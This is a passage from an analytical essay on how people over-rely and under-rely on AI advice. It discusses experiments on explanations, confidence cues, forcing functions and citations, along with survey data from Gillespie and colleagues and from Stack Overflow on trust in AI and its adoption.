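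Other evidence suggests that haste matters more than this. Srinivasan and Thomason slowed people's interaction with an AI adviser, which reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Thirty seconds may also be too short to reveal much about ordinary work, because people may not have time to type a question.

Wrong answers from language models are also well written. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial in Pakistan, calls this a "fluency trap". Steyvers and colleagues had already found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right. Whether fluency is an alternative to trust as an explanation for over-reliance depends on whether "trust" means trust in the system or in a single answer. A polished paragraph may convince the analyst that a particular total is correct, even if she has a low opinion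 of the chatbot in general.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) suggests that a text can persuade people even when they have a reason to distrust its source. In the experiment, people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. If trust in the adviser's motives had been important, this disclosure should have weakened the chatbot's influence. Human advisers who earned money for steering people also influenced choices, but less.

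Finally, people may follow wrong answers because checking takes effort and they gain little from it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested this with 180 people by varying what they were paid for. Rewards for making decisions independently reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. The researchers manipulated the rewards, so the result is evidence that the rewards caused the change.

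Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, helps to separate effort from trust. Some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. It is more likely that they thought harder about each answer than that they lost trust because the feedback exposed the AI's mistakes. A general loss of trust should have made them reject more of its right answers as well, but they rejected fewer (7.8%, compared with 12.4%).

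Even with money and feedback, the AI's wrong answers still lowered participants' accuracy. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, these participants got 45.5% right, while people with the same rewards and no AI got 64.2%.

Trust could still contribute in all these cases, since checking seems less worthwhile to someone who expects the answer to be right. But so far the experiments with the clearest causal results have changed the advice, its label, the time or the rewards, while the evidence about trust itself is mostly correlational. *Personalized to Persuade* varied the warmth of an AI and found no sign that warmth affected reliance by changing trust. Trust plausibly makes over-reliance more likely, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause.

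### The cost of relying too little

If people follow a system more often in general, they will follow more of its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Those who refuse to use it avoid its mistakes but also lose its help. In the control group of Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants asked the AI at most once and others at least twice:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at most once | 47.6% correct | 41.9% correct |
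| Asked twice or more | 77.2% correct | 26.8% correct |

The frequent users did about 30 points better when the AI was right and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Participants chose how often to ask the AI, so other differences between them may have contributed to this. Those who rarely asked reported less trust in AI, at least in the second experiment, where Shaw and Nave compared the two groups' trust.

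Experts can lose accuracy in the same way. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians who used conventional resources. Giving physicians the model did not significantly improve their scores. They may have rejected its correct suggestions, as Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors often did when their trust was low, or they may not have known how to ask it good questions, in which case more trust would not have helped much. Irlenbusch mentions other reasons people underuse helpful AI, including its opacity, concerns about autonomy and distrust of institutions.

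Which of the two costs is larger depends on how good the system is. Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough calculation. If *q* is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, and people react to its answers as they did in the experiment, then:

share of correct answers with access to AI = 71.0% × *q* + 31.5% × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds the 45.8% people achieved without AI when *q* is above about 36%. The next table separates the errors people make when the AI is wrong from those they make when it is right but they don't ask it or don't follow it.

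| AI is right on | People with access to it are right on | They err, and the AI is wrong | They err, but the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| 50% | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| 70% | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 90% | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| 95% | 69% | 3% | 28% |

With a weak AI, most of people's errors occur on puzzles that the AI also gets wrong, but once its accuracy exceeds about 70%, most occur on puzzles that it would have got right. When the AI is right on more than about 52% of the puzzles, people would make fewer mistakes by copying every answer than by deciding for themselves when to use it. Their over-reliance rate would then be 100%, because they would follow all its wrong answers.

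The calculation is only an illustration, because people who noticed that an AI was nearly always right would probably ask it more often. But it does show which way stronger models shift the balance. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to get the puzzles wrong, and today's best models are much stronger. When a model does a task better than its users, distrust now often does more damage than it did a few years ago.

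Checking also catches fewer errors when the model is better. When the analyst's chatbot got 10 of 100 figures wrong, checking 80 figures instead of 20 caught 5.4 more errors. If it got only one figure wrong, the same 60 extra checks would catch about half an error on average. At five minutes per check, as in the earlier example of when checking is worthwhile, each additional error caught takes her about 56 minutes in the first case and more than nine hours in the second. With the more accurate chatbot, she would be right to trust most of the figures without checking them.

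But people also give better models more important work. If the analyst starts using the chatbot for regulatory filings, a single wrong total could easily lose her company more than nine hours, so checking would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%. By then she would also have less practice at finding errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

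## What brings reliance into line with reliability?

Researchers have tried to correct bad reliance in two ways. One is to correct users' trust, for example by telling them how accurate a system is, which makes sense if trust decides what people hand over. The other is to change what users see with each answer, or to get them to check it, which makes more sense if reliance should rest on evidence. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, found 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. All the experiments took place online or in a laboratory rather than in people's ordinary work.

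### How a measure can lower both over-reliance and accuracy

People who follow a system less often usually miss some of its right answers too, so a measure can reduce over-reliance and still make their decisions worse. If the system's accuracy is *a*:

good decisions = *a* × share of right answers followed + (1 − *a*) × share of wrong answers rejected

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. Participants rejected 43.8% of the AI's wrong answers with one interface (A in the table below) and 35.4% with another (B). By that measure, A was better at preventing over-reliance, but its users also followed fewer of the right answers, 67.8% compared with 77.4%. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, participants made good decisions in 61.8% of cases with A and 66.9% with B. The other rows show what would happen if people behaved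 the same way with a better or worse AI.

| AI is right on | Good decisions with interface A | Good decisions with interface B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 75% (the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 95% | 66.6% | 75.3% |

Neither interface helped people much in telling good advice from bad. People followed right answers more often than wrong ones, by 11.6 percentage points with A and 12.8 with B. An intervention that improves reliance should widen this gap.

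### Telling people about accuracy and limits

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about a system's weaknesses helps. They showed 418 UK adults 15 skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that blurring or rotating a photograph of a lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot.

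The group that received this warning rated its trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. It also estimated the AI's accuracy to be about 6 points higher. The warning may not explain these differences, because this group also saw two examples, and its trust was not clearly different from that of people who saw the same examples without the warning. On a general trust questionnaire, the differences between groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' earlier attitudes to AI and other background factors.

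Ventura and colleagues also measured how far each person's ratings were from the AI's actual performance. For trust, the set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variance in this mismatch, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. They conclude that experience matters more than information given in advance. But this comparison favours experience, because the mismatch can differ between sets even if nobody has learned anything. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, for example, the mismatch would depend entirely on how accurate the AI was in each set. In the ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variance and the introduction another 5.4%. The ratings also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases.

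A confidence level for each answer may be more useful than a general warning, because it suggests which answers to doubt. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence level were right 89% of the time. The researchers had first adjusted the confidence levels to match the AI's accuracy. No group saw the AI's answers without confidence levels, so it is unclear how much the confidence levels contributed.

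### Letting users correct the system

Users might also learn a system's weaknesses by correcting its mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues, whose participants thought an unchanging system was getting better or worse, also compared kinds of feedback. In the first of three experiments, 107 people checked whether an AI had found the faces in a series of images. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces.

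According to their summary, redrawing the boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy. In the experiment's own tests, neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for accuracy was close. People who redrew the boxes did think the system had changed more for the worse. It made no clear difference whether participants believed the AI was learning from their corrections. In two text experiments, with 144 and 94 people, giving feedback had no clear effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

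None of these experiments measured whether the answers people followed were right. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people used a model more when they could adjust its forecasts, but this doesn't show that they used it better.

### Explanations and sources

Many researchers hoped that explanations would solve the problem, because a user who sees the reasons for an answer can judge whether they are good. Bansal and colleagues tested this with beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence level did not significantly improve accuracy. For the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, apparently because it made them more inclined to agree either way. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps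 because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

The researchers also tried giving reasons for two competing answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases but still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail because people use them only if they make checking easier. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

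The line showing the suggested route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, but not in small or medium ones. It also increased accuracy in the large mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more advice. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took as much work as solving the maze. When the part of the route beyond the wall was shown in blue, nobody followed a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. A bonus of 50 cents rather than 1 cent per correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

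This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 5-minute check was worthwhile only if more than about 11% of the chatbot's figures were wrong. If the chatbot linked each total to the right rows of the claims table, the analyst could check it in 1 minute, and checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 2%.

Explanations from language models are usually text, which is harder to check than a line through a wall. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which such explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which also reviews such research, adds that sources encouraged people to accept right answers.

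Physicians reacted to sources differently in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). With a language model's help, 46 physicians answered 82.6% of questions correctly, up from 70.8%. The table shows what happened when the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
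| Physician right, model wrong: failed to resist the model's answer | 8% | 65% |

Both kinds of reliance were higher when answers had citations, and the gap between them was 12 points instead of 26. The researchers sorted the answers by whether a citation supported them, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that sources help readers who open them and find that they contradict the answer, but make a wrong answer more convincing when they seem to support it.

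### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. Designers call these interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. They come from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how staff in those fields use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient and combines the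 three versions, which did not differ clearly. The first row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Had to answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: picked the right ingredient | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

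The interruptions reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but people probably also followed slightly fewer of the right suggestions than when they saw them immediately. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to 19, so the interruptions seem to have improved their judgement and not just made them warier. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so small losses on its right suggestions cancelled out most of the gain on its wrong ones. Accuracy on the whole task, including the replacement, was 35% with immediate suggestions and 33% with interruptions, a difference that could be due to chance.

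Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. It also describes a study in which people who saw only part of an AI's solution followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a slower interaction reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, which suggests that delay solves only part of the problem.

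### Words that express doubt

Chatbots can express uncertainty in ordinary language, and people react strongly to it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it was introduced by "I am certain it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But doubtful phrases discourage people from using right answers as well as wrong ones, so they help only if the chatbot uses them mainly when its answer is wrong.

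Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and people react to its wording as they did in that study. It begins 18 answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the rest with "I would answer it's". In the last row of the table, those 18 answers consist of 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
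| Never expresses doubt | 68% | 68% | 61% |
| Expresses doubt at random | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Expresses doubt more often when wrong | 62% | 36% | 62% |

When a system expresses doubt at random, over-reliance falls by 12 points, but people make worse decisions. Well-placed doubt nearly halves over-reliance but improves decisions by only about 1 point, because people also reject the 8 right answers that sound unsure.

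*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. Some of the 400 participants saw a reminder to verify the information, some saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red, and some got an argument that never stated its answer outright. The advice was right about half the time. On questions from the law school admission test, participants answered 36% correctly on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. If they had always known whether to switch, they would have reached 62%. None of the three measures made them significantly more accurate. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, but people generally got no better at deciding when to follow the model.

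### Changing behaviour without changing trust

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of behaviour changing without a clear change in trust. The interruptions reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but average trust was 3.91 out of 5 without interruptions and 3.72 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56. It stayed at 3.93 among the rest, yet they picked the right ingredient 26% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 9%.

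Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to exclude trust as a factor in their experiments by not telling participants how accurate the AI was or, in the main part, which answers were right. Over-reliance still changed with the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the size of the bonus. This suggests that people follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers when checking is easier or pays better, even if their opinion of the system stays the same.

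Measures that changed trust but not behaviour are harder to find, because studies of trust often record no behaviour. Ventura and colleagues' participants rated predictions but did not have to decide whether to act on them, so it is unknown whether the extra 6 points of trust would have affected what they did. Better evidence comes from Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 study, in which more accurate beliefs about an expert system hardly affected whether people would take its advice. Similarly, in Bansal and colleagues' study, 70% of participants who saw expert-written explanations for the beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence level, but the group given explanations was no more accurate.

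### When people and AI work together

Even with explanations and confidence levels, people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points. Whether the AI gave explanations or showed its confidence made no significant difference.

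The kind of task did matter. When people had to choose between fixed options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better. Only 34 results concerned creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The results also depended on whether people or the AI did the task better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the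 AI is wrong. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied, so when the AI was better, some of the accuracy was lost because people overruled it.

Generative AI has not removed this problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments, and by October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Both analyses probably overstate this loss slightly, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. People also may not know beforehand whether they or the AI would do better alone.

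In the new data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't mean the explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes. If an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, even if they also follow it more often when it is wrong.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. When they handled different parts of a task, they did better together than either did alone. The researchers did not assign the experiments to these arrangements, so other differences may explain the result. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance. The analyst could try this by having the chatbot add up the claims while she explains why they rose, instead of reviewing a whole report that it has written.

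## Does adoption wait for trust?

The European Commission's expert group warned that people might not adopt AI unless it was trustworthy. That warning is about whole populations, so experiments on single decisions can't test it. If people wait until they trust AI, few should use it without trusting it, and use should slow when trust falls. Surveys of the public and of programmers between 2022 and 2026 provide some evidence on both predictions.

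### Use is higher than trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, with partial funding from the consulting firm KPMG. Of the respondents, 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone willing to trust AI also used it regularly, 20% of respondents, or about three in ten users, used it without being willing to trust it.

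This is enough to reject the strict claim that people use only what they trust, but the gap is less striking than it looks. "Regular" use includes people who turn to AI only every few months. At work, 58% of employees counted as regular users, but only 31% used AI at least weekly. Many of the people who did not trust AI were undecided, since 35% of respondents were unwilling to trust it and 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. Nearly all the users who did not trust AI could therefore have been undecided.

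The size of the gap also depends on what trust means. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people were willing to rely on AI's output and to share information with it. Someone who relies on a chatbot's answers but would never give it personal data could get a low trust score. In separate questions about AI systems, 65% of people believed that AI gives accurate output and provides a helpful service, while 52% believed that it is safe, secure and ethical. The first figure is almost the same as the share who used AI, so nearly all users may have expected AI to help them, though the users and the believers need not be the same people.

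Trust correlated with use at 0.48, so it explained about 23% of the variance in use. That correlation is much higher than the average of 0.15 in Patton's review of experiments. One reason may be that respondents reported both trust and use in the same questionnaire. Another may be that the figure combines 47 countries, some of which are high on both. Expecting or experiencing benefits from AI correlated with use almost as strongly, at 0.40 to 0.41. Gillespie and colleagues did not report how well trust predicts use among people who see equal benefits, the comparison that would separate the trust view from the usefulness view.

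### Use rose while trust fell

The same research group had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The table compares the results with those from the end of 2024.

| Average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Feel worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work, even rarely | 54% | 67% |
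| Employees whose organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

Falling trust did not stop adoption, but it may have slowed it. Nobody knows how fast use would have grown if trust had stayed at its 2022 level. People may also have understood the questions differently over time, since they associated "AI" with different products before ChatGPT.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people came to trust AI less because they used it more and saw its mistakes. If so, the fall in trust was partly a result of adoption, and possibly a healthy one. But people also became more worried about AI in general, and two surveys can't show how much of the change came from their own experience and how much from the news.

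### Programmers from 2023 to 2026

Programmers took up AI early, and they can often test whether its answers work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. The share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

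Trust did not rise with use. *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (TechRepublic) reports that 42% of those who used AI tools or planned to use them in 2023 trusted the tools' accuracy at least somewhat. The share was 43% in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* and 33% in its *Developer Survey 2025*. The share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 30% in 2024 to 46% in 2025.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a different figure for 2025, describing a fall in trust from 40% to 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes both 29% and 33%. Both figures seem to come from the same question. In 2025, 29.6% of all respondents chose "somewhat trust" and 3.1% chose "highly trust", for a total of 33%. In 2024, 40.3% chose "somewhat trust", so the fall from 40% to 29% probably leaves out people who chose "highly trust", although Stack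 Overflow does not explain how it arrived at 29%.

Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question about trust, roughly the number who were using AI tools. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the one about trust, including the 21.5% who did not use AI. Non-users probably trust AI less, so including them would lower average trust even if no user had changed their mind.

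A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In 2025, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). Daily users made up 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so together they contributed:

0.471 × 49% + 0.177 × 30% = 28.4%

The overall figure was 32.7%, of which infrequent users and non-users accounted for 4.3 percentage points. Trust among current users was 36% if those points all came from non-users, and 42% if they all came from infrequent users. It therefore fell by between 1 and 7 points from 43% in 2024, less than the 10 points the headline figures suggest.

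### Did trust recover in 2026?

The 2026 results came out in October, and at first sight they show a dramatic recovery. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. But Stack Overflow had replaced the question. Instead of rating their trust from high to low, respondents now chose the statement that described them best:

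| Statement about AI's output | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI under any of these conditions. A programmer who tests every line of AI-written code could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her opinion. The 2026 results therefore can't show whether trust in accuracy kept falling or recovered.

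The best available substitute is a question about whether respondents view AI tools favourably, which changed less. The favourable share was 77% in 2023, 72% in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The unfavourable share was 20% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. Programmers' general opinion of AI seems to have stopped falling but has hardly recovered.

None of these surveys is a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Participation also fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to about 31,000 in 2026. Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the website are less likely to see the survey, which could make the results too negative. But AI enthusiasts may be keener to answer questions about it. Our World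 in Data also notes that Stack Overflow changed its question about use in 2026, so even the adoption trend is uncertain for that year.

### Distrust of answers, companies and effects on society

Programmers had to say how much they trusted AI's output, but most opinion polls measure something broader. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer.

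People can worry about AI without expecting its answers to be wrong. The analyst at the insurance company might worry about her chatbot because she thinks it writes excellent reports and could replace her. Many Americans have worries of this kind. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 64% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 44% expect it to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 84% of AI experts.

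People may also distrust AI companies. Most US voters doubt that the heads of these companies will put society's interests first, according to *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026). *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the big AI companies. Yet half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. If both figures are right, at least one Briton in ten uses AI weekly without being a fan of those companies.

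Opinions of institutions also dominate the statistical model that Gillespie and colleagues built to find out what predicts trust in AI and acceptance of it. Acceptance means approving of the use of AI. The model has four main predictors:

- Institutions: believing that current laws make AI safe, and that governments, companies and other organisations will use it in the public interest.
- Benefits: expecting good results from AI.
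- Literacy: having training in AI, understanding it and feeling able to use it.
- Risks: worrying about harm from AI.

Each can affect acceptance directly or by changing trust. Trust itself affects acceptance with a coefficient of 0.43, so one can calculate the total effect of each predictor:

total effect on acceptance = direct effect + effect on trust × 0.43

| | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
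|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The model explains 79% of the variance in trust, but one of its predictors is confidence that technology companies will use AI in the public interest. People with that confidence already trust the people behind AI, so we would expect them to say they trust AI too.

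The model also predicts whether people approve of AI, not whether they use it. Someone may disapprove of AI in hiring and still ask a chatbot to improve their own job application. The results suggest that better laws could raise approval of AI, at least if people noticed the laws and believed in them, but don't show that more people would use it.

### Reasons for not using AI

A more direct approach is to ask people who don't use AI why they don't. 27% of the employees in the 47 countries never intentionally used AI at work. They could give more than one reason:

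| Reason for never using AI at work | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Not helpful, required or used for their work | 58% |
| Prefer to work without it | 19% |
| Don't understand how to use it | 14% |
| Not approved or allowed | 14% |
| Don't trust it | 12% |
| No access, or don't want to pay | 12% |

Of all employees, 27% did not use AI at work, and 12% of those non-users mentioned distrust, which is only about 3% of all employees. In some rich countries, including the United States, Australia and Sweden, the share of non-users who mentioned distrust was higher, at 15% to 20%. Even there, distrust kept only a small minority of all employees from using AI at work.

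These answers support the view that usefulness decides adoption, but people's reasons can overlap. An employee who thinks chatbots get figures wrong may reply that AI is not helpful for her work, while a researcher would say she doesn't trust it. The preference for working without AI could also come from enjoying the work, wanting control or distrusting the system. Distrust therefore probably has more influence than the 12% figure indicates.

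Programmers who already use AI mention distrust much more often. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, distrust of AI's output was the most common challenge of using AI in a team or company, mentioned by 66% of those who answered the question. In February 2026, Stack Overflow asked almost 900 people what kept them from using AI to learn. Distrust of the results was the most common barrier for both daily users (38%) and weekly users (47%).

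Programmers differ from employees in general, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But the contrast makes sense. Someone who sees no use for AI in her job has little reason to consider whether its answers are accurate, while someone who uses it every day has to decide each time whether to accept what it writes.

### Four explanations for high use and low trust

One explanation is that most uses of AI require little trust. Someone who asks a chatbot for gift ideas loses almost nothing if the ideas are bad, and a programmer can run a short piece of code to see whether it works. That may be why nearly half of the programmers in 2026 said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. But trust predicts how often people use AI, so it may matter even if people can start without it.

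Trust may mainly limit what people hand over after they have started. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that when programmers work with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or repair systems that customers depend on. This explanation fits the evidence best because it also accounts for why users mention distrust more often than non-users do. However, programmers might keep AI away from important systems because they would have to answer for a failure, or because their employer doesn't allow it. The limits are also changing, as the share of programmers who used AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

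Low trust does not always make people careful, either. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes), and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Gillespie and colleagues do not report whether the people who skipped the checks were the ones who trusted AI most. Some of the unchecked output may also have been trivial, in which case skipping the check was reasonable.

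Using AI may also create trust. In 2025, 49% of the programmers who used AI daily trusted it, compared with 30% of those who used it weekly. The daily users may have learned what it does well and how to ask for it, or people who distrusted it may have used it less. Trust fell between 2022 and 2024, when use grew quickly, which suggests that use doesn't always increase trust. But regular use could still have raised some people's trust while worrying news and mistakes lowered the overall average.

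Finally, employers and competition may push people to use AI even if they distrust it. Almost half of employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work, and the share who said that their organisation used AI doubled in two years. But employers' instructions can't explain most of the growth, because 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while only 42% used tools that their employer provided. Many people seem to have started on their own initiative, although they may have done so to keep up with their colleagues.

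### Why comparing countries can't settle it

In countries where people trust AI more, they also use it more. The pattern is clearest when comparing emerging economies, such as India, Nigeria and Brazil, with advanced ones, such as Germany, Japan and the United States.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Are willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
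| Employees who use AI regularly at work | 72% | 49% |
| Employees who trust AI at work | 63% | 45% |
| Have had training in AI | 50% | 32% |

Willingness to trust ranges from 25–28% in Finland and Japan to 79% in Nigeria. A chart in Stanford HAI's report plots trust against use at work, with India and Nigeria at the top and the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany near the bottom. Such charts would look much the same whether trust drove adoption or use created trust.

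The pattern could also arise if trust and use did not influence each other. Young people, people with high incomes and people with AI training are all more likely both to trust AI and to use it. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between the two groups of countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but there are other possible causes. AI may bring larger benefits where doctors and teachers are scarce, which would make people both keener to use it and more favourable towards it. People in some countries also tend to answer surveys more positively, whatever the topic. An online survey probably also misses more of the population in Nigeria than in Norway.

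Even a perfect correlation between countries may say nothing about the people in them. Suppose 60% of people in one country trust AI and 40% in another, and that use is as follows:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust AI | 60% | 40% |
| Use among those who trust AI | 80% | 55% |
| Use among those who don't | 80% | 55% |

Trust in AI and use of it are related among individuals as well as across countries, but a chart of country averages can't show how strongly they are related among individuals. One country could have more trust and more use than another even if, within each country, people who trust AI were no more likely to use it than people who don't. The difference in use would then have to come from something else, such as cheaper access or more demanding employers.

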